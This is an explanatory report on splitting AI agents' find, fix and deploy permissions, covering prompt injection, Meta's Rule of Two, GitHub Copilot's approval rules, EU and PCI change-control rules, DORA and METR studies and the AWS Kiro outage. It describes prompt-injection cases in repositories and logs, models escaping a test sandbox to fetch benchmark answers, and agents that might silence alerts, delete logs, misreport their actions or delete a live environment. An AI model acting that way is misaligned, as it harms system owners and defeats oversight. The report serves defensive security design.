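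Security teams had a rule about this long before AI agents, control AC-5 in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. The control, as reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties*, requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to "define system access authorizations to support separation of duties". The team with one token has documented its separate duties but hasn't defined the access authorisations to support them.

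AC-5 lets each organisation decide which duties to separate, so it doesn't require separating detection from remediation. Its supplementary text, which also appears in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, does specify that staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. The stated aim is to reduce "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion". The need for collusion hinders a dishonest employee, who has to find a dishonest colleague. It is a smaller obstacle with AI agents, because text that misleads one agent may also mislead the next one that reads it, even if neither intends harm.

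### The argument from untrusted input

The security case for splitting permissions has three premises:

1. To find faults and incidents, an agent has to read material that outsiders can influence.
2. Text in that material can steer the agent.
3. If the agent can also change systems, whoever steers it can change them too.

It follows that an agent that reads such material shouldn't be able to change important systems on its own authority.

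The claim about reading is hard to dispute for most security work. A web server's log contains text that visitors' browsers sent. A support ticket contains whatever the customer typed, and a comment in open-source code may come from a contributor nobody on the team has met. Hiding this material from the finder would also hide the traces of an attack. A conventional fuzzer is an exception because it doesn't interpret text as instructions, but the exception no longer applies once a language model reads the surrounding code to diagnose a crash.

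Prompt injection means steering a model through the material it reads. A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text, and nothing reliably prevents it from treating a sentence in the data as an instruction. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) called prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". Newer models may resist it better, but an attacker can keep trying different wordings, and one success may be enough if the agent has powerful credentials. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) still told security teams to assume that what an agent reads is untrusted.

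OpenAI shows how steering an agent can lead to harmful action with the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private repository. The repository contains instructions to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. If the agent can merge its own work, both changes may reach the product. In OpenAI's recommended set-up, repository rules block the unsafe changes, and the agent can propose a fix but not merge it. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but the harm does not reach production.

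The same reasoning applies to honest mistakes, since an agent that misreads a log can do as much damage as one misled by an attacker. But this reasoning covers only changes, and a finder can also do harm by reading. If the finder can open customer records and contact any website, an attacker may be able to get the records out without altering anything. A "read-only" finder therefore needs limits on which records it can open and where it can send data.

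### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's rule is a compact version of this argument. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Meta says an agent must not run autonomously if its task needs all three and it can't start again with an empty context window (the text available to the model). In that case, the agent needs at least a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

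An agent that reads public bug reports, holds production passwords and installs its own patches has all three properties, and a team can remove any one of them. If the team removes the ability to change things or communicate externally, the agent becomes read-only and can still find bugs. An agent without sensitive access can still fix bugs in a test copy of the system with invented data.

The team could instead remove the untrustworthy input, and the rule would then let one agent both find and fix problems. Meta's example is an internal coding agent that changes production systems with little human involvement. Meta filters what the agent reads by author, and people review material the filter may have wrongly blocked. This could work for routine faults in code that only employees write. It is much less practical for investigating a break-in, because the evidence includes text the intruder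 chose.

The rule applies to sessions, so a single agent could investigate in one session and repair in another. That helps only if the handover carries no untrustworthy input. If the first session's report quotes a sentence that an attacker planted, the second session processes that sentence too, even though it started with an empty context window.

Meta lists agent mistakes, hallucinations and excessive privileges among the problems the rule doesn't address, and notes that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. An agent that follows the rule can still write a patch that leaves the fault in place.

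### A finder, a fixer and a deployment service

Suppose a company wants agents to look after its online shop. It could divide the access like this:

| Identity | What it can read | What it can change | How long its access lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | Code, alerts, tickets and selected logs | Nothing, except to add a report to a queue | One scan or investigation |
| Fixer | The report, its evidence and the code | One branch and a disposable test copy | One repair |
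| Deployment service | The approved change and the record of its approval | The live shop, by installing that exact change | One deployment |

The finder notices that some image uploads crash the shop. Its token lets it read the relevant code and logs, but not restart a server or edit a file. It puts the image that caused the crash and the original log lines in its report. The system records who or what started the investigation, which data the finder opened and which report it produced.

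When someone accepts the report, the fixer receives a different token. It reproduces the crash in the test copy, writes a patch on its branch and runs the tests. It has no production passwords, so it can't use them to log in to the live shop even if an attacker has completely misled it. The system logs each command, file change and test result.

The deployment service can be an ordinary program without a language model. It compares a cryptographic fingerprint of the patch with the one in the approval record and installs the patch only if they match. Since it doesn't interpret comments in the code, instructions hidden in them can't affect what it does. It logs the approver, the fingerprint, the machines it changed and the result. The security of this arrangement then depends on who can create an approval record, which the approval procedure determines.

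Microsoft recommends giving each agent a stable identity, a named human owner and temporary permissions. The agent starts with minimal access, gets more for a particular piece of work and automatically loses the extra access afterwards. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials restricted to one task and one destination. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want credentials to expire when the job is complete. None of them gives a duration in minutes, and a sensible duration would vary, since a scan may run overnight while a deployment takes seconds.

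Even if an agent's authorisation is set to expire, each request still needs to be checked. The agencies describe a customer-support agent that keeps using an old authorisation after an attacker has compromised one of its components. Microsoft recommends that every system the agent calls recheck the agent's role and scope each time, without assuming that the program coordinating the agents has done so. OpenAI points out that when something goes wrong, the team has to both stop the agent and revoke its token, because stopping the agent may leave a valid token with another service, and revoking the token doesn't stop work already under way.

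Microsoft asks that logs record the agent's identity, the role it used, the scope of that role, the resource, the action, the time and any user on whose behalf it acted. A shared identifier should link all the entries, from the original request to its effect on the final system. OpenAI's minimum list adds the approvals and the result. For the shop's upload fault, an investigator could follow the shared identifier from the crash report to the patch and then to the server that received it.

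GitHub has built something close to this design. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in an ordinary automated job on GitHub shares one level of trust by default, so a faulty or manipulated agent could reach login secrets and contact any outside server. GitHub Agentic Workflows runs the agent in a read-only job. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a check that then examines the agent's output and patches for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. Separate jobs post the comment or open the pull request only after this check.

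GitHub concludes that even a fully compromised agent can't directly modify the repository. However, the later jobs will still publish a harmful proposal if the check misses it. GitHub says the design adds one job per workflow, which is a small overhead for a control that doesn't depend on the agent behaving well.

### Who may approve Copilot's work

Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's coding agent, is a good example of a remediation agent with narrow permissions. According to GitHub's *Application card*, it works in one repository and can push changes to only one branch, which can't be the main branch when it starts new work. Its working environment is deleted after the session. It receives only the secrets that someone has added specifically for it, and none from the organisation's or repository's automated jobs. Each commit is signed, links to the session log, and names the person who started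 the task as co-author.

If a repository requires approvals, a developer who asks Copilot for a change can't supply the required approval. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, another reviewer has to approve the pull request before anyone can merge it. In earlier wording, GitHub stated more clearly that the developer may approve the pull request but the approval doesn't count. Without this rule, a developer could have an agent write a change, approve it as if it were a colleague's, and so satisfy a two-person review requirement alone.

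GitHub has since allowed AI to approve pull requests. On 27 August 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that its AI reviewer, Copilot code review, could automatically review pull requests written by bots, including Copilot cloud agent. Five days later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators could let the reviewer's approval count towards the required number of approvals. The setting is off by default, and a new commit cancels the approval, as it would a person's.

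Together, the two changes appear to let an organisation have one Copilot agent write a patch and another approve it. In a repository that requires only one approval, the patch could then get no human review. The two agents would have different permissions, but the organisation would be relying on the AI reviewer to catch a bad patch. GitHub's application card still advises customers to use AI review to supplement human review, not replace it.

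The reviewer is also less independent of the fixer than the permissions suggest. A repository can contain written instructions for Copilot's reviews, and GitHub says the reviewer reads them from the branch under review. This lets developers try out new instructions before merging them, but an agent with write access to its own branch may also be able to edit the instructions its reviewer will follow. Administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve, so they should at least exclude the instruction files and have a person check any change to them.

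An agent that can write to only one branch may still gain wider access through automated jobs. Many projects run these jobs, called Actions workflows, whenever someone pushes code. The jobs may have secrets or permissions that the agent lacks, and they may run the code it has just written. By default, GitHub therefore waits for a person to approve such jobs on Copilot's pull requests. This slows testing, and GitHub has added a setting that removes the wait (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository. A team that wants fast tests would do better to run them in jobs that have no secrets and can't write to anything important.

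### What still gets through

The finder's report can still be false when permissions are split. An attacker could plant text that leads the finder to report a login check as faulty and recommend loosening it. The finder can't edit the login code, but the fixer can, at least on its branch, and it has reason to trust the finder's report. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for this pattern, in which someone with little access gets a program with more access to act for them.

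The joint guidance includes a scenario in which agents hallucinate outputs and later agents accept them as true. It recommends separate agents for different functions, with "strict boundaries and operational controls" on the handoffs between them. For a fault report, one such control would be to make the fixer reproduce the fault from the original evidence before changing anything. In the login example, the fixer would look for a valid customer whom the check had turned away and wouldn't find one. The report could also keep quoted material separate from the finder's own description, and the fixer could treat both as claims to test. This makes an attack harder, but the fixer still reads text from outside.

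An attacker can also plant text that makes the finder mistake a break-in for routine maintenance, so that it sends no report to the queue. Limiting the fixer's permissions doesn't help in this case. Detecting the break-in would require another method, preferably one that reads different data.

Finally, the software that enforces permissions has vulnerabilities of its own. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, were supposed to complete a benchmark inside a closed environment. They escaped, partly by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability in software that OpenAI was hosting, and then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, an online library for AI research, to get the benchmark's solution. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that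 normally restrict such activity, so the test doesn't show how its products behave in ordinary use. But an agent that is good at finding vulnerabilities may also find them in the system that limits its access. The credentials and isolation around such an agent need the same testing as anything else exposed to a skilled attacker.

### Keeping the fixer away from alerts and logs

An agent can silence an alert without fixing its cause, so the fixer's identity should not have permission to change detection rules or alert thresholds. When a rule is too sensitive, the fixer can propose a change for the rule's owner to accept or refuse. The finder shouldn't control the rules either, because text planted by an attacker could lead it to turn off the alert that would have exposed the attack.

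Audit logs need stronger protection, since investigators use them to work out what the agents did. The fixer might delete them even without an attacker or bad intent. If old logs fill most of a server's disk, deleting them is an obvious way to get the server working again, but the company would lose its record of the past month. A conventional program that archives logs on a fixed schedule would free the space without giving the fixer permission to delete them.

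The agencies recommend isolating agents in "enclaves with no write access to logs" and holding any request to delete logs until a person reviews and approves it. They also recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs. OpenAI lists tampering with controls and audit evidence among the failures companies should test for before deployment.

An agent's actions can be logged even if the agent can't write to the log, because the systems it calls can write the entries. These entries are also more reliable than the agent's own account. An agent may report that it restarted one server when it restarted three, and the servers' records would show all three restarts. Microsoft warns that a log containing only the model's responses is useless for forensics, since it leaves out the tool calls and the decisions to allow them.

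### How far the official advice goes

All three guides support some separation between reading and changing, but they differ in how much.

Microsoft gives the most direct recommendation. When a workflow includes both evidence gathering and remediation, it advises teams to "use different roles (or different tools) for read versus write", and to require extra approval for high-impact actions such as deating data, exporting it or changing privileges. Using different tools is much weaker than using different roles, because an agent with both tools in the same session can read planted text with one and act on it with the other. Separate tools make the agent's actions easier to control and record, but only the extra approval can stop a change prompted by planted text.

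OpenAI separates permissions at a later point, between proposing a change and putting it into effect. Under its guide, permission to propose a code change doesn't include permission to deploy it, and untrusted material must not be able to authorise a consequential action by itself. This allows for products like OpenAI's own Codex Security, which finds a vulnerability and drafts the patch. The separation is reasonable for code, because a draft on a branch does little harm until someone runs or merges it. Operations often have no equivalent of a branch, and a command to change a firewall takes effect immediately.

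The agencies recommend defining separate roles, "such as 'Orchestrator', 'Reader' and 'Actuator'", and giving every delegation an expiry date. No agent should be able to change its own privileges. Moderate-stakes actions need approval from several agents, and high-stakes actions need a person's approval as well. The advice on moderate stakes looks too lenient given Zheng and colleagues' experiment, unless the approving agents check different evidence.

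The agencies also say that organisations should use agentic AI only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read strictly, this would rule out much of the repair work that security vendors now sell. In July the Australian Signals Directorate was more encouraging. It called agentic AI a potential "force multiplier for cyber defenders", but still advised companies to start with lower-risk uses and expand gradually.

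None of the guides gives figures for how many incidents separate permissions have prevented or how much useful work they have delayed or blocked, and nobody has measured either. Microsoft and OpenAI also sell agents, so both have an interest in presenting the risks as manageable. Still, the case for separate permissions depends less on experiments than the case for a second AI reviewer does, because permissions don't rely on an agent's judgement.

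### What the split costs

Separate permissions create more accounts to manage. A company with 20 applications, each with its own finder, fixer and deployment service, has 60 identities instead of the one shared account it might have had. Someone has to own each identity, review its permissions and eventually shut it down. The company also has to review permissions in combination. Microsoft describes an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection seems low-risk, but together they let the agent do things nobody approved as a whole.

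Diagnosis can also take longer. Suppose the shop's payment page fails once an hour, and only on the live system, so a test copy doesn't help. An engineer would turn on detailed logging for a while, or restart one server to see whether the failures stop. A read-only finder has to ask for either. If the diagnosis needs four such requests and each takes 20 minutes, separating the permissions adds 80 minutes.

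The company could reduce this delay with a narrow tool that turns on detailed logging for one service and turns it off after 15 minutes. The finder would technically be changing the system, but the tool would limit what could go wrong. Detailed logs can contain passwords or customer data, so the finder's access to them needs limits too. Isolating a machine during an attack is a bigger step and needs its own emergency rules.

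These delays create pressure to grant broader access. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad reading role because the job seems harmless. When the team later asks the agent to fix the problems it finds, the agent needs write access, and the team grants more than it intended instead of redesigning the role. Broad administrator rights granted to get a trial working also often remain after the trial succeeds. OpenAI adds that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people towards tools with less oversight.

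Making the narrow permission quicker to get than the broad one would help more than telling people to be careful, which probably won't solve this because the person granting access usually has a problem to fix that day. If an engineer can give the fixer one hour of access to one test server with a single command, they have less reason to hand over an administrator password. The access should also expire automatically because, as Microsoft warns, temporary access with no expiry becomes permanent in practice.

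## Who approves the change and how it reaches production

The shop's deployment service installs a patch only if someone has approved it, so the shop has to decide who can approve a patch, what they should look at first, and what to do if the patch turns out to be bad. Companies had a procedure for these decisions, called change management, long before AI agents. It covers any change to production, meaning the systems that customers use.

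### From request to rollback

A change begins with a request stating what will change and why. Suppose an agent has repaired the fault that crashes the shop when customers upload certain images. In its request, the agent should identify the exact patch and the servers that will run it, give evidence that the patch works, and explain how to undo it.

Someone then rates the risk, usually by how likely the change is to fail and how much harm a failure would do. A one-line patch to the payment code can deserve a higher rating than fifty lines in the image uploader. The rating determines how much review the patch gets, so the agent that wrote the patch shouldn't set the final rating. An agent that has mistaken a difficult fault for a simple one will probably also call its patch low-risk, and the patch will then get too little review. A conventional program can limit this problem by setting a minimum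 rating based on which files the patch changes.

After a change is approved, many companies release it in stages. Suppose customers upload 10,000 images an hour and the patch wrongly rejects 2% of them. If the shop installs the patch everywhere and notices the problem after an hour, it will have rejected 200 uploads. If it first sends 5% of uploads to patched servers, it will have rejected about 10. At a normal failure rate of 0.1%, those servers would have one failure every two hours, so ten in one hour is a clear warning.

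Rarer faults are much harder to notice. If the patch damages one image in 10,000, the same group of servers will produce one damaged image about every 20 hours, and the shop may have finished the release by then.

Monitoring also gives little evidence that a security fix works. Ordinary customers don't attack the shop, so a patch that leaves the vulnerability open looks as healthy as a correct one. Among the bad patches in Team Atlanta's study, a staged release might have exposed some that changed normal behaviour, but those that treated a symptom or had weak guards could have passed every stage. Someone still has to test the patched version against the attack and variants of it.

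If monitoring shows a problem, the usual response is a rollback, which returns the system to its state before the change. That is normally safe for a new shop feature, but rolling back a security fix reintroduces the vulnerability, possibly after attackers have learned from the published patch where to look. The shop would need another way to limit the danger in the meantime, such as turning off image uploads.

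Rolling back the code doesn't restore data. If a bad patch has overwritten customers' original images, reinstalling the old program won't recover them. An approver should therefore ask which effects of a change are irreversible and whether anyone has tested the backup.

### Pre-approved, normal and emergency changes

Companies commonly divide changes into three classes, according to when someone approves them.

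| Class | When someone approves it | An agent's fix that could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-approved, or "standard" | Once, for a whole type of change | Installing a supplier's routine security update |
| Normal | Before each change | A new patch to the shop's upload code |
| Emergency | After a shortened review, or after the change | A patch for a fault that attackers are already exploiting |

Pre-approval suits a task that a team has done many times, with the same steps and a tested rollback. An agent can install a supplier's update under such an approval if it follows those steps and stops when something unexpected happens. *AI Principles*, guidance from the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security standards for payment cards, allows a responsible person to authorise an AI system to choose and install patches. Depending on the risk, that person could give anything from one blanket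 approval to a separate approval for each machine.

Each patch that an agent writes is new code, so extending pre-approval to every patch that passes the tests would in effect mean accepting the agent's error rate. If that rate were near Team Atlanta's 20%, about one installed patch in five would be wrong. A company could reasonably pre-approve a narrow type of fix after its engineers had reviewed many fixes of that type and found very few errors.

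Most patches that agents write belong in the normal class. An engineer reads the patch and its evidence. If the engineer approves, the deployment service releases the patch in stages.

The emergency class allows a fix to go live before anyone has fully reviewed it. This is sometimes right, but it also gives people in a hurry a reason to call a change an emergency. An agent whose task is to close a finding quickly may do the same, so the fixer shouldn't be allowed to declare an emergency. The later review also has to be able to reverse the decision, and it has no practical effect if nobody ever removes an emergency patch.

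DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now at Google Cloud, recommends in *Streamlining change approval* that teams that release software often aim to make their normal process fast and reliable enough for emergencies too. This would remove much of the temptation to mislabel changes, though a company with no approvers available overnight would still need an arrangement for those hours.

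### What the rules require

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the European Union must follow Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, the European Commission's technical standards for managing risks in their computer systems. Article 17 requires "mechanisms to ensure the independence of the functions that approve changes" from those that request and implement them. The article covers all changes to software, hardware and security settings. Firms also need a procedure for abandoning a failed change or recovering from it. They may make emergency changes, including patches and workarounds, but must document, reassess and approve them afterwards.

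The article separates approving a change from requesting or implementing it, but it doesn't separate requesting from implementing. An agent could therefore find a fault, request a fix and write the patch without breaching this rule, as long as an independent function approved the patch. Article 10 also requires the firm to verify that it has remedied its vulnerabilities, but it doesn't specify who must verify this.

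It is unclear whether a second agent could be the independent function. The articles on changes, patching and access don't mention AI. Article 20 requires firms to identify both the people and the systems that access their data, so the drafters clearly had non-human users in mind, but Article 17 refers only to "functions" and doesn't specify whether they must include a person. If one team configures both agents and can change the approving agent's instructions, it is hard to call the approval independent, even if each agent has its own account. The case for independence is stronger if a different department is responsible for the approving agent, but relying on that reading without asking the regulator would still be risky.

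Some smaller financial firms follow a simplified regime under Article 38 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* (2024), but they too must have a change procedure and record every change. DORA here is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, not the DORA research programme.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) sets more detailed rules for companies that handle payment cards. They must review software written by or for them before release. If the review is manual, the reviewer must know secure coding and must not have written the code, and management must approve the result. Someone formally responsible for releases counts as management if they neither wrote nor reviewed the code.

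However, the standard also accepts automated review, and it requires a reviewer other than the code's author only "if manual code reviews are performed". Read literally, this lets a company use an AI agent to review code without showing that the agent is independent of the one that wrote the patch. The drafters were presumably thinking of conventional scanners, which don't write the code they scan.

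The company would still need a person elsewhere in the process. PCI DSS requires documented approval by "authorized parties" for every production change, and separate roles for development and production. It doesn't specify that these parties must be human, but the council's *AI Principles* advise against letting AI give management-level approval, because an AI system can't accept responsibility. They also advise against automating the whole path from writing software to deploying it without a human involved. The principles are guidance and don't change the standard. Under both documents, a second agent can review the patch while a person approves the change.

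PCI DSS also doesn't settle whether an engineer who asks an agent for a patch and then reviews it is "the originating code author". When a developer asks Copilot for a change, GitHub doesn't count that developer's approval. This seems the better answer, because someone who chose the task and steered the agent has much of an author's commitment to the result.

An outside assessor may eventually have to judge how changes are approved and released, and that assessor must be a person, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025). AI may analyse data and review documents for the assessor, but the human remains responsible for the final report.

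The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a public company's managers to assess their controls over financial reporting, but it has no rule about who may approve a code change. An outside auditor may examine the managers' assessment under *AS 2201*, a standard set by the PCAOB, the US board that oversees auditors. The change controls come from how companies and auditors apply the Act. The *SOX Compliance Testing Guide* from HelpMeTest, a vendor of testing tools, lists the usual ones: someone authorises the change before development, someone other than the developer reviews it, and the company tests it and releases it through a controlled process.

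These controls apply to systems that affect the accounts, such as the program that totals the shop's sales. They probably don't apply to the shop's image uploader. KPMG's *Importance of IT controls in ICFR* lists poor change management and missing segregation of duties among the recurring themes in adverse assessments of companies' financial controls.

The company and its auditor therefore have to settle whether a second agent can count as the "someone other than the developer". Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* summarises new guidance from COSO, whose internal control framework most US public companies use. COSO advises basing the amount of human review, approval and segregation of duties on the risk of each use and how far the AI's output drives decisions. An agent that corrects the sales totals would rank high on both. COSO's approach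 doesn't ban AI approval, but a company would have trouble using it to defend a ledger change that no person had looked at.

### Do approval boards prevent failures?

A company worried about its agents' patches might send them all to a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists from outside the team who meet to approve changes. The best-known evidence against this comes from a survey, DORA's *State of DevOps 2019*. DevOps is a way of working in which development and operations staff share responsibility for releasing and running software.

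DORA surveyed technology workers about how their organisations approve changes and how well they deliver software. It grouped respondents from low to elite performers by how often they deploy, how long a change takes to reach production, how often changes fail and how quickly service returns after a failure. Respondents whose organisations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

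It also found support for the explanation that slow approval leads teams to release their work in large batches, which have more ways to go wrong and make the cause of a failure harder to find. Adding another approval after each failure would then make the next failure more likely.

The finding about low performance partly reflects how performance was measured. Time to production is one of the four measures that define a low performer, and waiting for an approval board adds to that time. The failure rate is a fairer test, but DORA recorded it in broad bands, the lowest running from 0% to 15%. A board that cut the failure rate from 14% to 5% would have left its organisation in the same band.

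Causation could also run the other way. DORA points out that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so failures may be what leads an organisation to set up a board. DORA surveyed everyone at one point in time, which makes it hard to tell which came first. It also recruited through mailing lists and social media and asked people to pass the survey on, so the sample leans towards people who already know DevOps and probably like it.

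One sentence in the report appears to contradict the rest. It cites DORA's earlier research as finding heavy approval "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would mean heavier approval went with fewer failures. The next paragraph cites the same 2014 survey to support the finding that heavy approval has no such benefit, so the sentence is most likely a mistake.

Later surveys mostly agree. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that effective change management was strongly correlated with better availability (more system uptime). Sending every change to a board was not correlated with better availability, business results or failure rates. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* associates the most effective change management with automated testing and deployment, and with less manual approval. Puppet and CircleCI sell automation tools, and Google sells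 services to the same customers, so none of them is a neutral judge of manual work.

The surveys do make it hard to defend sending every agent's patch to a distant committee, but they don't count against having a separate approver. DORA agrees that "no individual should have end-to-end control over a process". Instead of committee approval, it recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change before it joins the main code. Automated tests run on every change, and the riskiest changes get extra scrutiny. The board then handles coordination between teams and makes business decisions, such as whether to accept more risk for an earlier release.

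A colleague who works on the uploader is more likely than a board member to notice that a patch guards the wrong function. But in 2019 the author and the reviewer were both people, so the survey is no evidence that a second agent would review the patch as well as the colleague.

### How people judge agents' patches

A project's maintainers would often reject patches that pass tests. In a March 2026 study, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 patches by AI agents without being told who or what had written them. The patches addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench with human-screened tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed those tests.

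METR already adjusted that result for inconsistent reviewing by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, the rate at which maintainers approved human-written changes. A model with 34% of its patches approved would therefore score 50%. Without the adjustment, approval rates were about a third to a half of the test scores.

Maintainers refused half of the patches and gave one main reason for each refusal: the patch didn't resolve the issue properly, broke other code, or was badly written by the project's standards. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mainly in how well the patches were written. Poor style matters to whoever maintains the code, but a badly written patch can still close a vulnerability, so a refused patch isn't necessarily broken.

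The agents were at a disadvantage because they got only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise the patch after a reviewer's comments. However, METR also made approval easier by telling maintainers to ignore missing tests. The changes were small, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions, and fixed ordinary issues rather than serious vulnerabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, is now well behind the best available, so today's agents would probably do better. METR found weak signs that maintainers' approval was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when METR counted only models that were the best of their time.

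A more basic limitation for choosing an approver is that the study recorded whether maintainers would accept each patch but did not separately check whether they were right. It therefore shows that human approvers add a judgement that the tests lack, but not how many bad patches they let through. The 68% figure suggests that this judgement depends partly on who is reviewing. However, maintainers rated the human changes as about 90% of the way to acceptance on average, so much of the disagreement was about finishing touches.

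### When patches arrive faster than people can read them

METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers thought the reviews were good, so they had reason to review carefully. An engineer with a long queue of patches has an incentive to rush. PCI DSS warns that code review is tiring and works best in small amounts, and recommends monitoring reviewers' workload.

When people review each other's code, review capacity partly keeps up with the workload, because each new developer can also review. An agent adds code to review without adding a human reviewer. Leano (2026), in *Xint's Auto-Remediation Approach*, says that Xint's security product often reduces the human time for a fix to under 30 minutes, including the check afterwards. At 30 minutes each, the 7,245 findings that Cloudflare's system left for its engineers would take one person about 90 working weeks, if each needed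 a fix.

A team that can't keep up with reviews will either let patches wait or approve them with less care. Suppose its agents write 100 patches a week, 20 of them bad, and its reviewers have ten hours. Reading a patch carefully takes half an hour, so they can read 20 carefully and skim the other 80. If careful reading catches 80% of the bad patches and skimming catches 10%, they will stop about 5 of the 20. The other 95 or so patches, including about 15 bad ones, will have a human approval on record.

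These catch rates are invented, and good evidence on how reviewers behave when agents send them many patches is hard to find. A team can measure its own catch rate by occasionally putting a patch with a known fault into the queue, with the deployment service set to block it, and counting how often the approver objects. This is like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, except that it tests the approver. It would also reveal approval by habit, which looks the same as a run of good patches in an ordinary approval log.

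Xint tries to prevent habitual approval by not offering a button that turns a suggested fix into a pull request. Engineers have to copy the code themselves, which Leano argues makes them look at it. This may help a little, but people can copy code without reading it. Xint also has a practical reason for leaving the button out, since as an outside service it usually can't build and test a customer's program without a lot of manual set-up.

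Limiting the number of patches an agent can have awaiting review would help more. In the example, a limit of 20 a week would let the reviewers read every patch, and about one bad patch would get through instead of 15. The other 80 faults would have to wait, so the team would need to choose the 20 most severe. Agents can help by grouping patches that share a cause and attaching the evidence the reviewer needs.

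### The Kiro interruption at Amazon

In December 2025 an AI coding agent was involved in a service interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Reuters, engineers let Amazon's agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

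Amazon disputes the explanation. It attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* places that region in mainland China. Amazon said the interruption was brief and that no customers had contacted it about the problem.

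The two accounts are easier to reconcile than Amazon's tone suggests, because an agent can choose a destructive action that a badly configured role then allows. In a statement quoted in The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*, AWS said that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting. But that request goes to the person using Kiro, who may well have set the task, so it doesn't provide an independent review.

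The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* reports that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, although such changes would normally require it. Amazon later introduced mandatory peer review for production access, along with other safeguards. The Decoder observes that this fits poorly with the claim that user error was the whole explanation.

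Peer review would have helped only if the peer had seen what Kiro was about to do. A colleague might reasonably have approved "changes to the cost tool", but on seeing a command to delete the environment would probably have asked how long rebuilding it would take. Approving access is therefore a weaker safeguard than approving a specific action, and Amazon's brief description doesn't make clear which it now requires. The Stack also noted that Amazon hadn't said who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

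The Financial Times reported a second incident involving Amazon's AI tools, in which again no second person had given approval. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The newspaper later said Amazon's position was that the incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service", so something may still have gone wrong internally.

The Financial Times' later report, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, also bears on whether mandatory review can work. Several Amazon engineers told the newspaper that job cuts had left their units dealing with more incidents needing a rapid response each day. If they are right, the people who are supposed to review the agents' changes have less time to do it.

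## Letting one agent detect and contain a live incident

Approving a change can take hours or days, and an attacker already inside a company's network can use that time to reach more machines. Security teams have therefore long let the program that detects an attack also take the first action against it. That action is usually containment, and remediation comes later.

### From alert to recovery

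A security operations centre is the team that watches a company's systems for attacks. Its software collects records from sign-in services, servers, laptops and network equipment, and raises an alert when the records match a rule. The messaging company Slack collects billions of such records a day. Its security engineers' main job while on call is to review the alerts, according to Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents*.

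In triage, an analyst decides whether an alert deserves attention. During investigation, the team establishes what happened and which accounts and machines the attacker has reached, and during containment it stops the attack from spreading. The team then removes the cause, for instance by deleting the malware and closing the security hole it came through, and returns the systems to normal use during recovery. These steps overlap in practice, since a team may isolate one machine while still investigating the next.

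AI agents now do much of the triage and investigation. Elastic, which sells software for searching logs, uses conventional queries to close obvious false alarms and agents to investigate the rest. Elastic (2026) reports that the accuracy of its AI triage rose from 60% to 92%, and that analysts now clear most alerts with a single click. It also reports that an investigation that took a person 30 minutes now finishes in under three.

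sysdesign-wiki's *Slack — Streamlining security investigations with agents* (2025) quotes Slack's engineers on a prototype agent that was sometimes excellent but at other times would "quickly jump to a convenient or spurious conclusion". Such a mistake wastes some of a person's time if they read the conclusion before anything is done, but it is more serious if the agent can act on the conclusion itself.

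### Automatic containment before AI

Antivirus software has combined detection and containment for decades. It compares files with descriptions of known viruses and moves any match into quarantine, where it can't run, without anyone approving the individual decision. Scripted playbooks work similarly. When a particular alert arrives, software carries out a fixed series of steps, such as suspending an account after a sign-in from an address that attackers are known to use. Other tools isolate a whole machine by cutting all its network connections except the one to the security team. In each case somebody has approved the rule in advance, much as companies pre-approve routine changes.

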